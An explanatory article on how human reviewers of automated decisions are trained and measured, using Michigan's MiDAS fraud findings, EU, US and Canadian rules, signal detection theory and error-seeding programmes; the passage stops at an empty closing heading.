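# Training human reviewers of automated decisions and publishing data on their work

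## What human review of automated decisions involves

In human review of an automated decision, a person checks what a computer system has decided about someone and can change it. Laws, agency rules and company policies promise such review for welfare payments, health insurance claims, medical diagnoses, deleted posts and closed accounts. How well it protects people depends on how likely the reviewer is to notice that the system is wrong. Many errors can go unnoticed, as in Michigan's unemployment insurance programme, where the state later re-examined more than 60,000 findings of fraud.

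### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The agency was short of money. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, recounts that it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a suit by five former claimants, reports that one of the agency's contractors also wanted to automate because staff were reluctant to find claimants guilty of fraud, a finding they thought too punitive. The court also describes in detail how MiDAS worked.

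Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment caused by an intentional, material misstatement or omission. MiDAS looked for overpayments by comparing claimants' records with the wages employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software divided the quarter's pay equally over 13 weeks. So a worker who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $400 every week, including the nine weeks on benefits.

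MiDAS flagged the mismatch and sent the claimant a questionnaire, in some cases to an online account they no longer had reason to open. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days (14 for people who dealt with the agency by post), MiDAS recorded a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, including "I needed the money", even if the claimant had just denied giving false information on purpose. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, plus interest at one percent a month. If the claimant did not pay, the agency intercepted tax refunds and garnished wages.

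People took part in this process, but it is hard to tell how much. Staff could carry out any stage, including the fraud finding, except generating the questionnaire. But they could make that finding with the same if-then rules the software used. An employee typed in the old handwritten answers of one plaintiff, Hyon Pak, and opened the investigation. The system's log shows that an automatic process moved the case to "issue closed" about four hours later. Yet one agency employee testified to seeing no sign of automated adjudication in the file, and another swore to having decided the claims personally. The agency eventually reversed the findings against Pak.

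Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using a computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015, after claimants had sued, and had trained staff make every finding from then on. It also agreed to review its earlier findings. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases in which the claimant had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The computer alone had resolved 40,195 of these cases, and the state reversed 85% of those findings. The other 22,589 cases had been started by the computer and then referred to an investigator, and the state reversed 44% of them.

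Accounts of MiDAS often give a higher error rate, 93%, which comes from a partial count of cases the computer had decided. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had by then re-examined 22,427 cases and overturned 20,965.

The drop from 85% to 44% may partly be the effect of the investigators, but the cases sent to them could have differed from the rest at the outset. The re-examination also covered only cases that had ended in a penalty, so it left out any flag that an investigator had rejected. The 44% is therefore the share of bad findings among those that got past a person, and it cannot show how many bad flags investigators stopped. A reversal also does not mean that the claimant was owed the money. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not meant to defraud anyone.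 The fraud findings in those cases were still wrong, because fraud requires intent.

Many of the errors that staff missed at the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency came from the rule they applied or from missing evidence, so closer attention would not have prevented them. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the reversals made up to that point in the agency's review of cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who applied the averaging rule perfectly would have made the same mistake as the computer. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

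Estimates of how often humans were involved differed. The district court noted an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of the fraud findings might have come from what an earlier group of plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication". According to the finished review, the computer alone had resolved 64% of the cases.

The review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a state court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people, some of whom, Carr writes, had lost homes to foreclosure. The state's new system, MiUI, took over benefit claims on November 9, 2026, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *General MiUI Questions*.

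### Before the decision, on appeal, or when the system fails

Michigan's investigators were supposed to catch errors before a finding went out. A person can also review a decision afterwards, on appeal, or take over when the system cannot do the task at all. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a policy paper on automated systems, gives everyday examples of each.

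Human consideration means that a person reconsiders what a machine decided, either before the decision takes effect or on appeal. Many places in the United States use software to compare the signature on a mail-in ballot with the one on file. If an election official looks at a mismatch before anyone rejects the ballot, the review comes before the decision takes effect. A traveller whom an automated identity check misidentifies at the airport can appeal to the person supervising the machines.

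In fallback, a person does the job that a machine has stopped doing, rather than reconsidering a decision. For example, a building manager opens the door when its card reader breaks. Fallback also covers people whom a working system cannot serve. Colorado once required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone and offered no ready alternative, so many people could not get benefits.

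The timing of a review matters a good deal to the person affected. On paper, Michigan's claimants could ask the agency for a redetermination, then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appellate commission and the state courts, as the federal appeals court explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The Michigan Supreme Court recounted one claimant's experience in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman to pay $19,910. He protested on time, and the protest went to the hearing office, which sent it back to the agency. The agency took his tax refund anyway in June 2015. It did not declare its findings void and return the money until the end of September.

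Claimants appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings from the period (4,955 were appealed and 62,784 were not). But when the state reviewed the unappealed findings on its own initiative, it reversed roughly 70% of them. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that many claimants had not learned of the finding until the 30 days for an appeal had run out.

### Automation bias and the measures of review

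The usual worry is that reviewers stop looking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithms in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to omission errors, where the reviewer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation from the machine.

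*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared people who prescribed with automatic alerts to people who prescribed without them. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. Participants with alerts made both kinds of error: they missed 28.7% more errors than the group without alerts when the software failed to give a needed alert (omission), and they acted on false alarms (commission). People also overlook errors when they work without software, so the experiment needed the group without alerts to show bias.

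Automation bias persists with newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Measuring a reviewer's work takes several rates, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a benefits agency's software screens 100 claims. It marks 40 as fraudulent, but 12 of these are honest. It clears the other 60, but 8 of these are fraudulent. So the software is wrong in 20 cases and right in 80.

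A reviewer then goes through all 100. The reviewer clears 8 of the 12 honest claimants and spots 2 of the 8 frauds that the software missed, which makes 10 corrections. The reviewer also wrongly clears 4 people whom the software had correctly flagged. The 4 honest claimants who are still flagged are commission errors if the reviewer just went along with the software. The 6 missed frauds that remain undetected are omission errors if the reviewer did not look because the software had not flagged them.

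The agency now sends out 30 findings of fraud. Six people appeal, and 3 of them win.

| Measure | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of the machine's wrong decisions that reviewers correct | 10 of 20, or 50% |
| False override rate | Share of the machine's correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change | 4 of 80, or 5% |
| Override rate | Share of all reviewed decisions that reviewers change, rightly or wrongly | 14 of 100, or 14% |
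| Appeal rate | Share of adverse decisions that the people affected contest | 6 of 30, or 20% |
| Overturn rate | Share of appealed decisions that end in a reversal | 3 of 6, or 50% |

An agency can calculate the last three rates from its own records. The catch rate and the false override rate also require knowing which decisions were right, which is expensive to find out. Michigan learned only part of this, after a lawsuit and a re-examination of tens of thousands of files. The state's routine records provided something closer to an overturn rate. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of all cases.

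### The Blueprint and the two disputes

The *Blueprint*, which the White House published in October 2022, calls on organisations both to train their reviewers and to tell the public how well the review works, two demands that people often make separately. Its opening disclaimer describes it as a non-binding white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and creates no legally enforceable rights. It sets out five principles for automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services.

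Under the fifth principle, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a person where appropriate. They should also have timely human consideration and a fallback if the system fails, makes an error, or affects them in a way they want to contest. All of this should be accessible and effective, should not burden the public unreasonably, and should come with suitable training for operators (the *Blueprint*'s word for the people who run and review such systems). In sensitive areas such as criminal justice, employment, education and health, a person should consider any high-risk decision before it takes effect. Whenever possible, organisations should publish an assessment of how these human processes perform, and the *Blueprint* lists the figures to include.

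The *Blueprint*, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gives the example of an unnamed unemployment fraud system that cost people wages and tax refunds without "a review by a person". The description fits Michigan's system well enough, but an investigator had handled more than a third of the findings that Michigan re-examined, and 44% of those did not hold up either. The Office seems to have recognized that involving a person was not enough, because its paper concedes that people make mistakes too and asks for training.

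The training passage applies to anyone who administers an automated system, interacts with it or interprets its outputs. They should learn about the system, how to interpret its outputs in light of its purpose, and how to mitigate automation bias. The training should be repeated regularly to keep up with changes in the system. Organisations should also keep assessing whether the people and the machine together produce appropriate results, since a system that tested well on its own may do worse once people act on its output. Whoever governs the system should see those assessments and have the power to change how the human part works. Some binding laws now also require training.

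There were doubts long before 2022 about whether training can do what the passage asks of it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. This does not quite contradict the *Blueprint*, which refers to mitigating the bias rather than preventing it, but it leaves open how much mitigation to expect and from what kind of training.

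There are three views on training reviewers. One is that they need AI literacy training, which teaches how AI systems work, where they fail and how to judge their output. Another is that they need failure-exposure training, in which they are shown real machine errors and learn whether they caught them. The third is that either kind of training will achieve little while reviewers lack the time, information or authority to disagree with the machine.

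Supporters of publication want organisations to regularly publish figures on their human review and fallback, so that outsiders can judge whether the promised check works. Opponents would withhold or limit the figures because they believe readers will misinterpret them and people who want to cheat the system will use them.

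## The case for teaching reviewers how the system works and fails

Michigan's software averaged wages over a quarter, so it could show $400 of earnings in a week when a claimant had earned nothing. The figure doesn't look wrong, so an investigator would have had reason to doubt it only if they knew that it was an average and that no employer had reported it. The obvious next step would then have been to ask the employer for the weekly payroll.

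The case for AI literacy training is that a reviewer who does not know what a score means, what data it leaves out or which groups the system serves badly has no grounds for disagreeing with it. Such a reviewer can accept the system's decision or act on a hunch, which can add errors. In the earlier example, the benefits software was wrong about 20 claims in 100, and the reviewer who changed 14 decisions, 10 of them rightly, cut the errors from 20 to 14. A reviewer who changed 14 decisions at random would on average correct about 3 and spoil about 11, raising the errors to about 28. Overriding reduces errors only if the reviewer is right more often than not, so urging reviewers to disagree more without giving them grounds for it could make results worse.

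Researchers who study human oversight also treat ignorance as one cause of failure among several. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, give three reasons why reviewers may not catch a system's errors: they may rely on it too much, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. One of their examples is border control, where police officers review software's analysis of airline passenger records before deciding whom to investigate. The software produces only probabilities, so an officer who cannot interpret them has little to contribute. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, argue that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something needs doing and have enough control to do it. Supporters of training need only claim that it can provide the understanding, not that it also provides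 the control.

### What the course contains

A useful course covers one particular system and begins with its intended purpose, because the purpose limits what the output can prove. The mismatches that Michigan's software flagged were some evidence of an overpayment but very weak evidence of the intent that a fraud finding requires. A reviewer who understands this will look for evidence of intent elsewhere or decline to find fraud.

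Reviewers then learn which records the system uses, how old they are, and which figures it calculates itself. They also need to know what information it never receives. Reviewers can read a letter from a former employer or telephone the claimant, and if they know the software did neither, they know where to look first.

The course also covers the kinds of case the system has got wrong before. These might involve people with common names, short credit histories or recent changes in circumstances. An organisation can compile a list of them from pre-launch tests, successful appeals and earlier overrides. The list will be short for a new system, so the organisation has to keep adding to it.

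Confidence scores need more explanation than they usually get. A score of 0.9 may mean that 90 of every 100 similar cases in testing turned out as predicted, or it may only rank the case above others with lower scores. Overall accuracy figures can mislead even more. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and that the software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It then flags 180 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. It classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, but only 180 of its 670 flags, or 27%, are correct. A reviewer who has heard that the system is "95% accurate" may treat each flag as nearly certain.

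The course covers automation bias by explaining omission and commission errors and teaching habits that may reduce them, such as reading the evidence before the recommendation. Experiments can test how much a warning changes people's behaviour, and the 2010 review of the research reached a pessimistic conclusion.

The course should also teach reviewers when and how to override a decision, including how much evidence they need, whether a second person must agree, and which screen or form to use. It should teach them to distinguish a single bad decision from a faulty system. Reviewers correct an error in one file themselves, but if the same error turns up in many files, someone has to stop the system, and reviewers should know whom to call.

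Finally, they learn to record their reasons. A note such as "The weekly wage is an average; payroll shows no work after week four" lets a colleague check the decision, whereas "Disagree with score" does not. Thirty such specific notes in a month would show managers that the fault lies in the rule. This fits the framework of Gaube and colleagues, which distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which designers watch results over a longer period and repair the system. Designers can use reviewers' notes for this second kind of oversight.

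### An example: one loan file

At a hypothetical bank, software recommends declining any loan with repayments above 30% of the applicant's monthly income. An applicant wants a loan that would cost her $900 a month. The software puts her income at $2,500, calculates a ratio of 36% and recommends declining the loan, with 91% confidence.

A reviewer without training checks the sum, finds that $900 is 36% of $2,500, and agrees. A reviewer who has taken the course knows that "income" on this screen is the average of 12 months of deposits. The file also contains payslips, which the software does not read. They show that the applicant has earned $4,000 a month for the past six months. For the six months before that, she was on parental leave and received $1,000 a month. The $2,500 average is correct, but the repayments would take only 22.5% of what she earns now.

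So the lesson on inputs helps the reviewer find the error. The list of error patterns would also have helped if the bank had already noticed that its software treats people returning from leave badly. The lesson on confidence scores keeps the reviewer from giving weight to the 91%, which the software calculated from the same misleading income figure. Knowing the intended purpose does not help here, since the software is doing the job the bank bought it for. The instructions on overriding tell the reviewer whether they may approve the loan directly or must correct the income and run the software again. A note such as "income averaged over parental leave" lets the bank count how often this happens.

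The training worked in this example because the evidence was in the file and the reviewer was free to use it. Understanding the software would not have helped the reviewer spot a well-forged payslip. And if the bank's policy had defined income as a 12-month average, the reviewer would have seen the problem but could not have fixed it, as may have happened to investigators in Michigan.

### Training duties in the European Union

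The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* recommended training but did not require it. The European Union's AI Act does impose duties, in three places. They fall on "providers", which develop AI systems, and "deployers", which use them in their work.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers AI literacy, which the Act defines broadly as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The article has applied to all providers and deployers, whatever the risk of their systems, since February 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU weakened this duty in July 2026 through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the old and new wording side by side in a marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the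 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of it.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds that organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. According to its preamble, strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies in particular. In return, the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives. Before the change, data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal, reported that a public repository already held more than 40 literacy initiatives from companies and public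 bodies, and that national market surveillance authorities were overseeing compliance.

Article 4 does require organisations to consider their staff's experience and the context in which they will use the AI. Even so, a general introduction to AI might satisfy it without covering much of what a reviewer needs. Article 14 comes closer to the course described above, but it covers only high-risk systems, a category that includes many of those used for credit, hiring and public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

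- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene in the system or stop it

The list does not include recording reasons. The duty also covers only how the provider designs and supplies the system, so a provider could meet it with a clear interface and good instructions, without running any training. The article mentions training only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can lift that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

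The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers are free to decide how to organise this. They must monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months, but the article does not require them to measure how often their reviewers catch its errors.

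The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but postponed both. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, the duties will now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

If a system was on the market or in use before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old loan system indefinitely without coming under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

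### Training duties in the United States and Canada

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, tells federal agencies how to manage AI. Its first memorandum to require training was M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). For AI that affected people's rights or safety, agencies had to ensure "sufficient training, assessment, and oversight" of operators, so that operators could interpret the output, act on it and combat problems such as automation bias. Agencies had to train operators periodically on the specific product, and update or repeat the training if a significant change to the system made it inaccurate. For systems that affected rights, agencies also had to test whether performance differed significantly between demographic groups. The results would make good material for a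 lesson on error patterns.

OMB replaced that memorandum in 2025 with M-25-21, as the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, notes. The new training clause is much like the old one, but it refers to managing "associated risks" and no longer mentions automation bias. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that systems that decide on federal benefits and loans or detect fraud in government services are high-impact. An agency must stop any high-impact use that does not comply, but small, short pilot programmes are exempt, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would raise overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations.

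M-25-21 also excludes any system that works only by rules people have written. If a federal agency used software like Michigan's, which found fraud by if-then rules, the memorandum probably would not cover it, and the agency would have no duty under the memorandum to train the people who checked the findings.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires more training for systems with greater impact. The version that took effect in 2019 sorts systems into four impact levels. The lowest level requires no training, and the next requires only documentation of how the system works. At the third level, staff must complete training courses. At the highest, they must take courses repeatedly, and the department must have a way to verify that they have done so.

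The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology apply when a business uses software to make significant decisions, for example about loans, housing or jobs, without human involvement. Human review counts as involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules do not prescribe a training course, but a business that wants its review to qualify needs reviewers with that knowledge.

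| Rule | Whose training or knowledge it concerns | By when | Must anyone test the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff of all providers and deployers | February 2, 2025; weaker duty since July 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | People who oversee high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028; later for some older systems | No |
| M-24-10 (US, replaced in 2025) | Operators of federal AI that affects rights or safety | December 1, 2024 | "Assessment" of operators, with no measure given |
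| M-25-21 (US) | Operators of high-impact federal AI | April 2026, when agencies had to have documented compliance | "Assessment" of operators, with no measure given |
| Canada's directive (2019 version) | Federal staff who work with the system, depending on its impact level | April 2020, for new systems | Only that staff completed the training, at the highest level |
| California's rules | Reviewers whose work is to count as human involvement | January 1, 2027, for businesses already using the technology | No |

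### Why the rules set no catch rate

The main objection to these duties is that they require instruction but don't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. An organisation could run a course every year, keep attendance lists and satisfy most of the rules with reviewers who catch almost no errors. Some organisations may do even less. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as evidence for Article 26(2). A chart can show who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person can tell a good output from a bad one.

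The duty concerning automation bias is especially hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines what it means in law to require that overseers be enabled to stay aware of the bias. An inspector can check that a manual mentions the bias but cannot easily check whether a reviewer is aware of it, and a reviewer who is aware may still give in to it. The paper also finds that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a bank employee with two minutes for each file may follow the software's advice however well the provider has explained its limits.

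Defenders of the rules reply that a general law cannot set one figure for every task. The AI Act covers software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and software that ranks job applicants, and errors are much easier to find in some tasks than in others. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that success at detecting errors depends on the overseer's ability, how detectable the errors are and what the overseer can do about them. In the bank example, a reviewer might catch nearly every mistake that comes from averaged income but almost no forged payslips. A legal minimum of, say, 80% would be too easy for the first kind of error and impossible for the second. Reviewers could also reach any catch rate by overturning every decision, including the correct ones. Article 14 instead requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context.

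This is a good reason not to write a single number into a general law, but a weaker reason not to require measurement. A law could make each organisation measure its reviewers' catch rate and false override rate, and set its own targets for each system. The "assessment" of operators in M-25-21 could be read as requiring this, but an agency could also satisfy it with a quiz at the end of the course.

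## The case for practice on known errors

A reviewer who can state on a quiz that the bank's income figure is a 12-month average may still miss, on the two-hundredth file of the week, the one applicant whom that average misrepresents. Supporters of failure-exposure training see spotting such cases as a skill. They believe people acquire it by doing the task without the machine's help, encountering the machine's actual errors, and learning right away which ones they missed.

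A reviewer could do the job for years without getting much better at it, because everyday work offers little practice at catching errors and little feedback. The recommendation is already on the screen, it is usually right, and a reviewer who wrongly accepts it seldom hears of the case again. In Michigan, an investigator who confirmed a bad fraud finding would probably have learned of the mistake only through an appeal, and few claimants appealed.

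Much of the evidence for practice comes from studies of people searching X-ray images, because researchers can plant a knife in a bag and know the right answer. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had people look for knives in images of cluttered bags over five sessions, and they became faster and more accurate. Eye tracking showed that accuracy improved entirely because people got better at recognising knives, not because they scanned the bags more effectively. If the same holds for reviewing files, telling reviewers to look harder will help less than showing them many examples of the machine's errors. Psychologists in Berlin have tested this idea by letting trainees experience the failures of an automated aid.

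### Skill and suspicion

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling good decisions from bad ones, or simply by overriding more often. Psychologists measure the two separately using signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements.

In the theory, each file leaves the reviewer with some impression of how wrong the machine's decision looks. Wrong decisions leave stronger impressions on average, but some correct decisions look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the standard version, the impressions from correct decisions follow one bell curve and those from wrong decisions follow another of the same width. The reviewer overrides every decision whose impression passes a threshold.

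Let H be the catch rate and F the false override rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(5%) is −1.645 and z(95%) is 1.645. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is zero for a reviewer who overrides correct and wrong decisions equally often. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive value means the reviewer leans towards accepting the machine's decisions.

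A reviewer who catches 50% of the wrong decisions and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct ones has a sensitivity (d') of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645 and a criterion of −½(0 − 1.645) = 0.82. If the agency warns its staff that automation bias is common and that they should challenge the machine more, this reviewer may become more suspicious without learning anything about which decisions are bad. In that case, d' stays at 1.645 while the criterion falls, say by half, to 0.41. The catch rate rises to about 66%, and the false override rate rises from 5% to just under 11%.

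The table applies these rates to 10,000 decisions, of which the machine got 500 wrong. The last row shows the results if practice raised d' by 1, a large gain, and left the criterion unchanged.

| Reviewer | d' | c | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors missed | Correct decisions spoiled | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 1.645 | 0.82 | 50% | 5% | 250 | 475 | 725 |
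| After a warning that only raises suspicion | 1.645 | 0.41 | 66% | 10.9% | about 170 | about 1,030 | about 1,200 |
| After practice that raises d' by 1 | 2.645 | 0.82 | 69% | 1.6% | about 154 | about 152 | about 306 |

With the warning, the reviewer catches about 80 more errors but wrongly overrides about 560 more correct decisions. The warning is worthwhile only if a missed error does about seven times as much harm as a wrong override, which might be true of a cancer diagnosis but is probably not true of a parking fine. Even before the warning, this reviewer increased the number of mistakes from the machine's 500 to 725. The practised reviewer catches slightly more errors than the suspicious one and makes about a quarter as many mistakes.

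A good AI literacy course could also raise d', and the formulas do not show which training would raise it more. They do show that evaluating a course requires the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate, because reviewers could catch more errors just by becoming more suspicious.

### Why people miss rare errors

If a system is right 99 times in 100, its reviewer is looking for rare errors, and people are bad at finding rare things even when they know what they are looking for. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

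Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists at a Boston hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas 30% had been missed in the clinic. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the others was found by at least one.

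The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% of the healthy cases, against 27%), though that difference could be chance. The rates give a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, and a d' of 1.37 and 1.79. So the radiologists were more reluctant to report a cancer in the clinic, and they may also have been somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory readers knew that no patient depended on them, but they did better even though that knowledge would more likely make people careless.

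Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which suggests that the published record exaggerates the effect. People may also miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes the misses mainly to wandering attention.

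Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. The only remedy that helped was interrupting the work with a short burst in which targets were common, appearing in half the images. After each answer in the burst, the computer gave feedback and circled any target in red.

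The team later tried the burst on newly trained US airport screeners, 125 of whom took part in one of two experiments. They searched five sets of simulated bags. At most 5% of the bags in the first three sets held a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth set, half of the bags held a threat and the screeners got full feedback. Threats were rare again in the fifth set. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners found more threats in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

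The burst also increased false alarms in Wolfe's earlier tests. Caruso and colleagues describe its effect as a more liberal criterion, meaning that people need less evidence to flag something. This makes it similar to the warning in the table. It suits work in which a miss is far worse than a false alarm, but an agency should not count it as a gain in skill.

Scattering known targets through the work may be better. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. In one version, the researchers mixed 50 known targets, each followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary searches, of which 10% contained a T. The students found more of the ordinary targets, with a gain about as large as from a burst, and false alarms stayed around 2% or lower. That looks more like a gain in sensitivity, although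 there were too few false alarms to calculate d' properly.

The same researchers then had people search for two targets, a T and an O. When every known target was a T, people got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had met most often. An agency that seeded only wage-averaging errors might therefore train reviewers to find only those. Very rare kinds of error are a particular problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

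Feedback also has to be selective. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" in experiments that gave feedback after every search. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. This is an argument for giving reviewers feedback on the known errors, but not every time the machine was right. Becker and colleagues found that known targets helped even without feedback, but they still recommend it, since people who miss a known target don't learn that it was there unless they are told.

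### Seeding errors, step by step

Airports have long placed known errors in their staff's normal work, a practice called threat image projection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works at one European airport.

The airport starts with a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of prohibited items, each item shown from four angles. More than half are bombs, and most of the rest are guns and knives. Staff replace at least 10% of the images every year. As screeners work, the system picks an image at random and projects it at a random position in the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It did this to 2.9% of bags. The screeners know about the system but not which bags it will alter.

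A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projection, since the bag could also hold a real threat. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The system records each projection as a hit or a miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold. At many airports, these screeners must also pass a test before they return to the machine.

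Evans and colleagues did something similar with medical records, which are closer to the files of a benefits office. They gave each old mammogram a fictitious name and identification number and a matching history. The radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report, and the researchers kept all the planted cases out of the official record. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. The researchers found the process laborious but thought hospitals could turn it into a routine audit.

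A benefits agency could build its own programme from closed files:

1. Choose decisions that the machine got wrong and the agency later reversed, covering many kinds of error. Add correct decisions, disguised in the same way.
2. Change the names and numbers, and slip the files into the reviewers' queues at a rate of perhaps 2%.
3. When the reviewer submits a decision, reveal that the file was a test and show what was wrong with it, for example that the weekly wage was an average.
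4. Block the file from every system that sends letters, stops payments or seizes tax refunds, and remove it from the agency's statistics.
5. Add the result to the reviewer's catch rate or false override rate.

The correct decisions matter because airport systems of this type count only hits, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100% while holding up the queue. The fourth step needs care because a seeded case processed as genuine could harm a real person or stop a payment. Unlike an airport screener, a reviewer may also want to telephone the employer. Someone must then play the employer, or the agency must restrict its seeded errors to those that a careful person could find in the file alone.

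### How much a score can show

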